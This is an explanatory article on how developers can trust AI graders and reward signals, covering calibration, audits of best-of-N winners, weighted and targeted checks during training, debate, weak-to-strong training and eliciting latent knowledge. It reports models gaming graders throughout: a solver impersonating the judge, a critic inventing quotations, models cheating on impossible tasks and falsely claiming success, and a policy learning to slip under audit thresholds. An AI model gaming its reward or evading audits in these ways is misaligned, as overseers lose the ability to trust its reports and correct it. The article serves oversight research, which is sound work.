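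Suppose the predicted scores for 10,000 answers average 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, and experts who score 500 of those answers find that the predictions were 0.04 too high on average. The corrected estimate is 0.66. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error is about 0.018. With only the 500 expert scores, it would be about 0.026 if those scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. The predictions therefore make the estimate more precise, and the expert scores correct its bias.

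Landesberg tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies. These were a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the same model run a second time, the same model with different instructions, a larger Llama model, and one instructed to give poor, confusing answers. GPT-4.1-nano supplied the cheap grades, and GPT-5 supplied the reference scores.

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The intervals based on uncalibrated grades missed it in all 50 repetitions because they were narrow and centered on the wrong value. The best of the intervals based on calibrated grades contained it about 95% of the time. Calibration mattered less for ranking, where it raised the share of policy pairs in the right order from 91% to 94%.

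### Testing whether a calibration still applies

A calibration learned on one policy's answers may be wrong for another's. To check, a developer can collect reference scores for a small sample of the new policy's answers and test whether the calibrated scores match them on average. Landesberg suggests collecting 50 to 200 reference scores per policy. The calibration learned from the original Llama model passed this test on the second run, the policy with different instructions and the larger model, but it overestimated the quality of the deliberately unhelpful policy's answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

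A policy that has learned to exploit its grader could fail in the same way, so developers should run this test on the trained policy's own answers. If the policy fails the test, they can recalibrate on labelled answers from that policy or rely on reference scores alone.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. With 100 labels and a residual standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error is about 0.04, so the test could easily miss a bias of 0.03, which may be as large as the difference between two good policies. Errors can also cancel out. If a grader overrates the 2% of answers about drug interactions by 0.5 and underrates all the others by 0.01, the average residual is almost zero. Landesberg recommends separate tests for subgroups where such differences matter.

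The experiment also doesn't test the hardest part of the problem, which is whether either grader matches what people want. Its reference was another AI model, GPT-5, so the results show only that a cheap grader can stand in for that model. The 95% figure excludes the unhelpful policy, for which the calibration was wrong.

### Can AI predictions replace people in an experiment?

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) considers replacing the people in an A/B test with a language model that predicts their reactions. It shows that calibrated predictions give the right effect under two assumptions. The first is Prentice's condition, with the model's prediction as the surrogate. The second is comparability, meaning that the relationship between predictions and human reactions is the same in the new experiment as in the old ones.

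They used the Upworthy headlines too, but asked GPT-4o-mini to predict clicks directly. In 417 experiments comparing a headline that was a question with one that wasn't, using a question lowered the share of people who clicked by 0.116 percentage points.

| Source of the estimate | Estimated effect (percentage points) | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.116 | 100% |
| Raw AI predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
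| Calibrated with a straight line | −0.056 | 48% |
| Calibrated with boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Calibrated with a random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The last two methods can fit curved relationships, and Persson and colleagues conclude that they close the gap with the human result. The remaining differences are small enough to be chance, but the best estimate is only about two-thirds of the true effect. The data are therefore consistent with both a method that works and one that underestimates effects by a third.

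The paper also includes a falsification test. Under Prentice's condition, the average residual should be zero in both the treated and control groups. When the researchers calibrated on the earliest 80% of the experiments and tested on the rest, the straight line failed, with an average residual 3.8 standard errors from zero, while the two flexible methods passed. But the researchers pooled the two groups for this test, so errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out. If a method overpredicted clicks by 0.1 points in one group and underpredicted them by 0.1 in the other, it would pass even though its estimated effect was off by 0.2.

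Tests on past experiments cannot show that the assumptions hold for a new kind of change. *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, Spotify's general-audience account of the research, calls headlines a near-ideal case because language models have read so much about what makes people click. The effects of a new layout or pricing plan would be harder to predict. An experiment on people is valid by design, but replacing the people with AI predictions makes its validity depend on the assumptions, which are least certain for the most novel changes.

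### Why random checks can fail after selection

Suppose experts check 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find that the grader hasn't badly overrated any of them. If the true rate of such errors were 0.3%, the experts would find none only about 5% of the time, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.3%.

Best-of-100 gives such errors many more chances to matter. If they occur independently at rate $p$, the chance that a batch of $N$ answers contains at least one is

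$$1-(1-p)^N \;\le\; Np$$

With $p = 0.003$ and $N = 100$, the chance that at least one answer is overrated is 26%, and the simple upper limit $Np$ is 30%. In the worst case, an overrated answer wins whenever there is one, so a grader that passed a careful audit could choose a bad answer for about a quarter of users.

The developer can avoid this by auditing the winners. This means running best-of-100 on 1,000 prompts and having experts check the 1,000 selected answers.

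| Audit with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate among best-of-100 winners |
|---|---|
| 1,000 random answers | 26% |
| 100,000 random answers | 0.3% |
| 1,000 winners | 0.3% |

Both audits of 1,000 answers take the same amount of expert time. Auditing the winners also requires generating and grading 100,000 answers, but that usually costs little compared with paying experts.

*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) proves general versions of these results. It studies models that predict how well a design, such as a material or a neural network, will perform, rather than reward models. The mathematics of choosing the highest-scoring candidate is the same in both cases, but no policy in the paper learned to exploit the scores.

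According to their theorems, an audit of winners can show that the selected candidates are as good as their scores suggest, but not that the search rarely discards a much better one. That stronger guarantee requires far more checks. An audit needs about 30 checks with no errors to show that at most 10% of winners are overrated, whereas Ma and Zhao's method needs about 6,700 to show that at most 10% of searches through 100 candidates miss a much better option. They proved that no other method can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

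### What happened on real design problems

Ma and Zhao tested their theory on three tasks for which they knew every candidate's true performance. Two tasks were to find good settings for a machine-learning method, and the third was to find a good neural network among 15,625. They trained many predictive models, then compared the results of random audits with the results when each model chose the best of up to 1,000 candidates.

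The random audits poorly predicted how often a model would pick an overrated candidate. Two models trained with the same recipe overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates, but when choosing from 1,000, one never picked an overrated candidate and the other always did. Other models overrated up to a third of random candidates but rarely picked an overrated one, because their errors weren't near the top of the ranking. A random audit can therefore reject a safe model as well as pass a dangerous one.

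Across 432 trained models, Ma and Zhao compared two ways of predicting how much quality a model would lose when choosing from 100 candidates. A 120-round audit of winners had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the actual loss, depending on the task and training data. For $R^2$, the usual measure of predictive accuracy, the correlation fell as low as 0.33. The winner audit has an advantage here, as they acknowledge, because it measures almost the same thing it predicts, but that similarity is also the practical reason to use it.

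A developer auditing a grader before training has no answers from the trained model to check, but can write some that training might produce. Arunkumar and colleagues did this for graders of explanations, measuring how often each grader preferred the worse of two explanations and counting a tie as half an error. The error rate was 4% for the grader with 5% random errors and 21% for the one that ignored padding, a flaw that training later exploited. It was 50% for the grader that checked only the final decision, although that grader did less damage in training.

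Such an audit can only be as accurate as the reference it checks against. When the researchers removed one access rule, 10% of the correct decisions changed, and an auditor working from the same incomplete rules would have found no errors.

### Checking a few answers during training

Developers can also use reference judgements to correct the reward during training. Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, tested how many reference judgements this takes. A small language model solved arithmetic problems, and each prompt included a classmate's suggested answer, which was right 30% of the time. Half of the reward came from a model that estimated whether the response was correct, and half was a bonus for copying the classmate. A program could check whether a response was actually correct, but most training runs used it for only a small share of responses.

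Replacing the flawed reward with the true one whenever an answer is checked hardly helps when checks are rare. Suppose a copied wrong answer has a flawed reward of 0.6 and a true reward of 0, while an independent right answer has a flawed reward of 0.4 and a true reward of 1. With 5% of answers checked, the average reward is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 for the wrong answer and 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.43 for the right one, so training still favours copying.

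The remedy is to give each check enough weight to stand for all the answers that weren't checked:

$$R = \tilde Y + \frac{V}{\rho}\,(Y-\tilde Y)$$

Here $\tilde Y$ is the flawed reward, $Y$ the true one, $\rho$ the share of answers checked, and $V$ is 1 if the answer is checked and 0 otherwise. With $\rho = 0.05$, the correction is 20 times the error. The copied wrong answer earns 0.6 if unchecked and 0.6 − 20 × 0.6 = −11.4 if checked. On average it earns exactly 0 and the right answer earns exactly 1, which are their true rewards. The averages match the true rewards whatever the flaw in $\tilde Y$, as long as the checks are accurate and the developer chooses at random which answers to check.

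| Reward used in training | Share of answers checked | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward only | 0% | 31.8% |
| Flawed reward, KL penalty ten times stronger | 0% | 79.8% |
| Simple replacement | 5% | 32.0% |
| Simple replacement | 20% | 44.8% |
| Weighted correction | 5% | 96.5% |
| Weighted checks, flawed reward ignored | 5% | 97.5% |
| True reward | 100% | 98.2% |

With the flawed reward alone, the model ended up copying the classmate 99.7% of the time. Weighted checks on 5% of answers prevented this almost as well as checking all of them.

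Training on the weighted checks alone ended at 97.5% accuracy, so the flawed reward was not necessary, but it sped up learning. Accuracy averaged over the whole run was 93.8% with the flawed reward and 90.1% without it, because the correction is less noisy when the flawed reward is closer to the truth. However, Wang used 4,096 checked answers to build that reward, so the runs that included it needed about 5,400 checks in total for 25,600 training answers, or 21%.

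The conditions were also favourable. The model was small, a program did every check without error, and the exploit was so common that a 5% sample contained many cases of it. If only one answer in 10,000 had used an exploit, the 25,600 training answers would have contained two or three, and random checks would probably have missed all of them.

### Random or targeted checks?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, asked which answers to check when the budget is limited. They trained models on programming and number puzzles, using a weak automatic test and, for some of the answers that passed it, a stronger test. At the start of training, each model was already cheating the weak test on about a quarter of its answers.

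Li and colleagues trained with GRPO, so a cheat gained most when few other answers to the same prompt passed. In a group of 16 answers, a cheat scores 3.75 standard deviations above the group's average if it is the only one to pass, but only 0.56 above if 12 answers pass. They therefore checked the groups with the fewest passes first.

In the programming task, the budget allowed checks on a third of the passing answers. Targeted checks brought cheating close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Checking random answers under the same penalty and budget rule left cheating at 46% to 56% late in training and used about twice as many checks in total.

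The penalty for cheating wasn't increased to make up for the cheats that escaped, which helps explain why the random checks failed. An answer that passed the weak test earned 3.5, an honest failure earned 0.5, and a cheat that the strong test caught earned −2.5. If random checks catch a third of cheats, a cheat still earns about 1.5 on average, more than an honest failure.

On the number puzzles, the researchers also tried correctly weighted random checks. These reduced cheating, as Wang's results would suggest, but the models' accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than with targeted checks. Checking every passing answer gave results within about two points of the targeted method, so the likely cause is noise from a few very large corrections. Weighting removes the bias in the reward, but it can make learning less effective.

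*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found less advantage in targeting, with random and targeted checks improving its policies by almost the same amount per thousand audits. It also found frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones, even when the expected penalty was the same. Its targeted audits covered answers on which scores disagreed by more than a threshold, and slightly more answers than expected fell just below that threshold (an excess of 3.7%, compared with 0.1% under random audits). The policy didn't escape the audits on a large scale, but the pattern suggests that a policy can learn from a fixed rule what to avoid.

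Targeted checks also can't directly measure how common errors are, because the developer chose which answers to check for a reason related to cheating. A developer who wants to correct the policy and also know its error rate needs to keep some checks random.

### When an audit expires

An audit covers only the grader, the source of answers and the use of the scores that it tested. If it finds no errors in answers chosen as the highest-scoring of 100, that result doesn't cover answers chosen from 1,000, where a rarer error has ten times as many chances to appear. Further training changes the source of the answers, so an audit of one checkpoint gives only indirect evidence about the next.

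Changing the grader has the same effect. Spotify warns that a calibration learned today may not be valid in six months, because companies update and replace their language models. A developer who uses another company's model as a grader may not control when the model changes.

An audit's result can still hold after its formal guarantee has lapsed. Ma and Zhao shifted the mix of candidates towards weaker neural networks. Their worst-case guarantee became uninformative once 3% of the mix had changed, but actual failures first exceeded the permitted rate at a shift of about 20%. Repeating the audit, which again took 120 evaluations, restored a valid guarantee in all 48 cases. In practice, developers rarely know how far the answers have shifted, so they have to repeat the audit to find out whether its result still holds.

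A grader's own grades can't be used to renew an audit of it. Ma and Zhao construct a case in which a search treats a model's predictions as measurements. Because the predictions keep agreeing with each other, the search certifies the wrong candidate with complete confidence and without any real tests.

Relying on an audit can also keep a developer from noticing that the audit's result no longer holds. Once a company automatically launches every change that raises grades enough, it no longer runs A/B tests on those changes. If higher grades stop leading to better results for users, the tests it still runs on other changes may not reveal this. Schultzberg therefore recommends running a full A/B test on a random share of the changes that would otherwise launch automatically.

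Repeated attempts also weaken an audit. Suppose an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing. A developer who trains 20 such models and audits each one has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Before relying on a model that passed, the developer should audit it again on fresh answers. This is possible only if someone can tell which of those answers are right.

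## What can justify trust when no case can be checked?

For some questions, nobody can tell which answers are right. Suppose a patient who takes lisinopril asks a model whether it will be safe to take a new painkiller with it for ten years. Nobody has taken the two drugs together for that long, so no pharmacist can check the model's answer. Developers face a similar problem when an AI system writes research that reviewers can't fully follow.

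When no case can be checked, developers have only indirect evidence that a training signal is reliable. Several graders may agree. The signal may do well on easier questions, planted errors, or questions whose answers the experimenters know but hide from the graders. Some answers also turn out to be right or wrong years later. To rely on any of this evidence, a developer needs a reason to think that the signal works the same way on the questions nobody can check.

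### What agreement can show

Suppose three equally accurate graders give yes-or-no verdicts, and any two of them agree on 82% of answers. If they do better than chance and make their errors independently, each is right 90% of the time, by the calculation in the section on raters. If a shared false belief instead makes all three wrong on a fifth of the answers, the same 82% agreement means that each is right only 70% of the time. A majority vote is right 97% of the time in the first case and 76% in the second.

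Adding graders doesn't solve the problem, because agreement alone can't distinguish easy questions from ones that every grader gets wrong. Suppose instead that the fifth of answers on which the graders always agree are easy ones that they all get right. Each grader is then right 90% of the time, but the pattern of agreement is exactly the same as with the shared false belief, however many graders there are.

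Statisticians can estimate accuracy from agreement if they assume raters share no errors. Their latent-class models treat the right answer as a category that nobody observes. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that starts with a guess at each right answer, such as the majority verdict. It estimates each rater's error rates from those guesses, uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

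Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, considered two medical tests given to the same people in two populations with different rates of disease. Two tests can give four combinations of results, and the shares of those combinations must add up to one, so each population supplies three independent numbers. These six numbers are enough to estimate six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the disease rate in each population. The method requires the tests' errors to be independent among people with the same true condition. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) explains that it also requires each test to be equally accurate in both populations.

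Training signals are likely to violate both assumptions. AI graders often share errors, as the comparisons with clinicians showed. A developer could treat a model's answers before and after training as the two populations, but training can lead the model to produce answers that exploit the grader's weaknesses, which changes the grader's error rates.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because two graders who give opposite verdicts can't both be right. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, compared five AI graders for a dental hygiene coach before asking experts to review any answers. The comparison showed that one grader reported false claims no other grader found. The researchers leave final validation to experts.

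### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Some researchers have used agreement as the training signal. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested two rewards that don't require known correct answers. With majority vote, a model answers a question several times and earns a reward whenever it gives its most common answer. With self-certainty, it earns more for answers it gives confidently.

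Only models with extra mathematical pretraining improved when trained on majority vote. A general model with 3 billion parameters improved on science questions at first, but collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. Training on self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

Majority vote can only strengthen an answer that a model already favours. If the model gives the right answer in 50% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 40%, training makes the right answer more common. If those percentages are swapped, training makes the wrong answer more common and the right one may disappear, but the reward still rises as it does in the first case.

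Rahman and colleagues got a weaker Llama model to learn from the majority vote among its own answers after first training it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on 43,500 worked solutions with correct final answers. Even their original experiments used known answers to remove problems that a model always or never solved. The experiments show that self-agreement can sometimes build on knowledge that came from checked answers, but not that it can replace checking.

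### Hiding the answers from the judge

Researchers can imitate the hardest case by using questions that they can answer but the judge can't. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed doing this with AI systems that know more than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts try to get good answers with the system's help, and the experts then check the results. Researchers call this sandwiching because the system's ability lies between that of the two groups. Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran early sandwiching experiments on question answering in 2022.

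Debate is one way to help the weaker judge. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. They hoped exposing a false claim would be easier than defending one.

Early tests of debate had mixed results. In 2022, short debates about reading passages didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, debates between skilled people significantly improved it, but debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in experiments from 2023 and 2024 were more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. That comparison favours debate, since an adviser free to choose might have given the right answer. Debate helped most when the debaters could see evidence that the judge couldn't.

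Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both of these advantages. One copy of a strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and another copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the solution was right. The table shows how much the judge's macro F1 improved when it heard from the critic as well as the solver.

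| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on prompt |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could easily be due to chance. In the other three pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The main benefit was that the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Most of this benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

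Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, so a judge can benefit from criticism on problems it usually can't solve. But Gemini could still check whether a proposed rule fitted the examples in the puzzle. The judge may have nothing comparable to check when it assesses an answer to the patient's question about the new painkiller.

### Debate as a training signal

Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models, so their solvers had no chance to learn how to fool the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of training at Google DeepMind. A Gemini model learned to solve difficult mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, while a weaker model judged. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

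Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less accurate during training. The solver learned to add comments impersonating the judge, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. With a critic, the judge remained accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
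| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. Peak performance rose only about two points, but staying near the peak may matter more, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments it wrote ever longer criticisms and won almost every debate, so the researchers imposed limits of up to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply in an extra round made up for some of the judge's weakness. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly.

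The judge in the main experiment could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own, so the results don't show how well debate works when the judge can solve none of them. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Joshua Engels and colleagues that varied the gap in ability across four oversight games. Debate did best at any given gap, but all four succeeded less often as the gap grew. A developer would therefore need results for a gap at least as large as the gap in the intended use.

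### Training on a weaker model's labels

OpenAI researchers introduced another test in 2023, called weak-to-strong training. A weak model labels examples, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Researchers then use correct answers to measure how much of the stronger model's ability the training brought out:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{trained student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

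If the teacher is right 60% of the time, a student trained on its labels 75%, and a student trained on correct labels 80%, the result is 0.75, because training on the teacher's labels closed 15 points of the 20-point gap. The result would be zero if the student only matched its teacher.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways of doing this. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset in a week. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, with 800 hours of combined work.

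This is strong evidence that a student can sometimes learn to perform much better than its teacher. But both models were small, and the agents could send their methods to a server that scored them. Such a server can't exist where nobody knows the right answers, and without it the agents would have had no way to tell their good ideas from bad ones. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reports that the gains disappeared in production.

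### Planted errors

A developer who can't check a grader's verdicts can plant errors in the work it grades and count how many it catches. Suppose a grader catches 45 of 50 planted errors and also reports 18 real ones. If it catches real errors at the same 90% rate, there were about 20 and it missed two. If real errors are subtler and it catches only 30% of them, there were about 60 and it missed 42. The test doesn't show which rate is right, because people can plant only the kinds of error they can think of.

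Training makes the second possibility more likely. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that training for human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a body of research while another team, also with AI help, tries to find them. This would test subtler errors, but only those the first team and its agent could invent.

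A useful variant is to give models impossible tasks. If a programming task has no solution, any claim to have solved it is false, so researchers can test honesty without being able to do the work themselves. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on such tasks 45% of the time and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Both models now have successors, but the method still works.

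### From easy questions to hard ones

Another approach is to train a signal on questions that people can answer and hope that it carries over to harder ones. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained one on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it on much harder material. They also tested methods that use no labels.

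Some of the results were good. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on number comparisons ranked a safe sequence of computer commands above a malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it did so 67% of the time.

The methods often tracked whatever feature was most prominent in the model's internal activity. When Canavan and colleagues added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by over ten percentage points. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method's labels matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts.

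The methods were also about as confident about political values, where no factual answer exists, as about mathematics. A developer therefore can't use that confidence to identify questions the methods can't answer. If such a signal failed on the new painkiller, its output wouldn't reveal the failure.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some answers that nobody can check today will be checkable later. A developer can record a grader's verdicts now and compare them with the results when they arrive. If the grader gives 200 answers a 90% chance of being right, about 180 should turn out right, and 170 or fewer would suggest overconfidence. Bowkis and colleagues propose a faster version that uses research whose results are already known but came too late to be in the model's training data.

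*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the discovery of Neptune as an example of impressive success at predicting the unseen. Urbain Le Verrier calculated the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle found it within about a degree of that position. Le Verrier later used similar reasoning to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan. But Vulcan doesn't exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit. Le Verrier's method had failed on a problem that looked much like the one it had solved.

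A grader's record on questions with quick answers may also not carry over to questions with slow ones. A grader could have an excellent record on side effects that appear within a month and be unreliable on damage that takes ten years. By the time the ten-year results arrive, the developer will have replaced both the grader and the policy. If a mistake could be catastrophic, waiting to see whether it happens is not an acceptable test.

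### How people came to trust thermometers

Psychologists have long had to validate measurements without a trusted standard. They cannot check an anxiety questionnaire against an independent reading of someone's anxiety, because none exists. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described how to establish what they called construct validity. Researchers start with a theory of how the quality relates to things they can observe, then test whether the scores behave as the theory predicts. For example, a theory might predict that anxiety scores will rise before an exam, fall after effective treatment and have little to do with vocabulary. If a prediction fails, the questionnaire, the theory or the experiment may be at fault.

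A developer could test a grader of medical answers in the same way. Its scores should fall when someone removes a necessary warning, stay the same when only the tone changes, and be higher for specialists' answers than for students'. Each test checks a relationship that should hold even when nobody knows the right answer. Passing them would make the grader more credible, though a grader that shared the specialists' mistakes could pass them all.

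Thermometers are an encouraging example. As the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), their makers could not show that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter without comparing its expansion with the true temperature, which they had no other way to measure.

In the 1840s, the physicist Henri Victor Regnault judged each type of thermometer by whether instruments of that type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, so they couldn't all be right. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities. This agreement gave him a reason to prefer them, though it didn't prove them accurate. Later, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) used the theory of heat to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. Scientists could then work out how far real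 gas thermometers differed from that definition and correct their readings.

Agreement between instruments was therefore only part of the reason to trust them. Scientists also had a theory that explained why the instruments worked and predicted their errors. Nobody has a comparable theory of how graders judge answers.

The comparison also fails for the more basic reason that a policy trained against a grader changes its behaviour to get higher scores, which water doesn't do. A relationship between score and quality that held across thousands of earlier answers may no longer hold once the developer starts rewarding the score. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some graders out of training and using them only for measurement. But if they repeatedly choose the models that those graders score highest, they are again selecting for the graders' errors.

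### The latent-knowledge objection

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People judge its plans by looking at predicted camera footage. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, could look perfect to them, even though the system needed to represent the tampering to predict the footage.

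The developers want to ask the system whether the diamond is really there. They train a part of it, called the reporter, on simple situations where people are sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. The direct translator reports what the system's own model of the situation implies. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and gives that as its answer. In the simple situations the two always give the same answer, but when a plan fools people, only the direct translator reveals the theft.

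Better ratings don't remove the problem, because even ratings without mistakes give both reporters the same score. If people make mistakes in training, the human simulator copies them and scores higher. For the new painkiller, ratings would reward a model for predicting what pharmacists would conclude at least as much as for reporting what it has worked out about the drugs. Predicting people's conclusions differs from reward-seeking, because the reporter need not represent a grader or care about its grades.

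Friedl and colleagues proved formal versions of both halves of the argument. They consider an idealised system that performs optimally in all circumstances, and an evaluator who rewards the answers that he or she thinks most likely. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every such system will be dishonest. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that simulates the evaluator. This second result applies to any method that judges systems only by their behaviour and doesn't favour some equally capable systems over others.

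### Replies to the objection

The second theorem shows that training can go wrong, but not how often it will. Among systems that behave alike, real training is more likely to produce those that are easier to learn. A system that reports what it already represents might be easier to learn than one that predicts what a person would believe, since that prediction could require a detailed model of the person's reasoning. Weak-to-strong results give this argument some support, because students avoid some, but not all, of their teachers' errors. However, Christiano and colleagues conclude that favouring simpler reporters is not enough in the worst case.

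Direct evidence shows that models can contain knowledge their raters lack and that researchers can sometimes extract it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that fit together well according to the model. On a task where people were right 60% of the time, the method reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels. The people's labels were perfectly consistent, so agreement among them would have been a misleading sign of accuracy. But the method fails when the model doesn't already have the concept the developer wants. For example, it couldn't discover that the researchers had defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun.

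Another approach is to look inside the system, where the theorem about behaviour doesn't apply. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one such proposal. A reporter that acts as a human simulator must contain something like a description of how people think, so a second model could test how much the reporter's internal activity helps to predict people's beliefs. Training could then penalise reporters whose activity helps too much. The risk is that training would favour a simulator whose workings the second model can't read.

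In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried telling a model how good its evaluator was. They trained a small model to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right, with a reward that often favoured agreeing with wrong answers. Each prompt stated, as a percentage, how easily the evaluator gave way to the user. The percentage ranged from 50% to 150% in training, and the researchers then tested the model at 0%.

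Agreement with wrong answers fell to an average of 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the figure. The method worked in six of nine runs and failed in the other three. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for unbiased ones. This raised the share of even-handed answers from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the model had scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the label prevented only about half of the decline. The method also requires the developer to describe the evaluator's faults, which is hardest when nobody has noticed them.

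Debate can also help. If a critic shows people that the camera was moved, their beliefs change, so a simulator that predicts those beliefs has to change its answer too. This helps only when the critic finds the deception and people can follow the explanation.

### What a sufficient argument would contain

These replies make it reasonable to look for an argument that could justify trusting a signal, but none of the experiments provides one yet. The argument would have to specify which questions it covers, which policy will answer them, how strongly training will optimize against the signal, and what error rate is acceptable. It would also have to explain why errors should be no worse on questions nobody can check than on the questions used for testing.

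The most important tests would use questions on which the raters are confidently wrong and the experimenters know the truth, because these questions separate an honest model from one that predicts people's beliefs. Before testing the policy, the experimenters should train it against the signal, with as large a gap in ability between policy and judge as they expect in use. They could also change only what the model is told about its raters, as in the contrastive-belief test, since the raters' beliefs shouldn't affect an honest model's answers.

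Evidence from several methods is stronger only if the methods could fail for different reasons. Suppose a developer thinks a signal is equally likely to be sound or unsound and gives it ten tests. A sound signal passes every test, and an unsound one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, a signal that passes all ten has a 0.1% chance of being unsound. But if there is a 10% chance that all the tests share a flaw that lets any signal pass, the chance that the signal is unsound is about 9%, and more tests with the same flaw can't bring it below that.

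Bowkis and colleagues see this as a central difficulty for AI-written safety research, because ten correct papers can all depend on one doubtful assumption. A safety case based on debate can have the same weakness. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 outline of such a case in which an accurate judge is only one requirement. Training must also converge, the models must explore enough possible strategies, and a debater must not be able to win with arguments too complicated for the judge to check.

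A single finding could defeat the argument. A hidden-truth trial might show that training taught the policy to win approval for wrong answers, or that the policy answered honestly only when it expected the experimenters to know the truth. Accuracy might fall steadily as the gap between policy and judge widened, with no sign of levelling off before the gap reached the size the developer needs. Or tests thought to be independent might turn out to rely on the same grader. Any of these would remove the reason to expect the signal to work on unchecked questions, even if it still scored well on every question that people could check.
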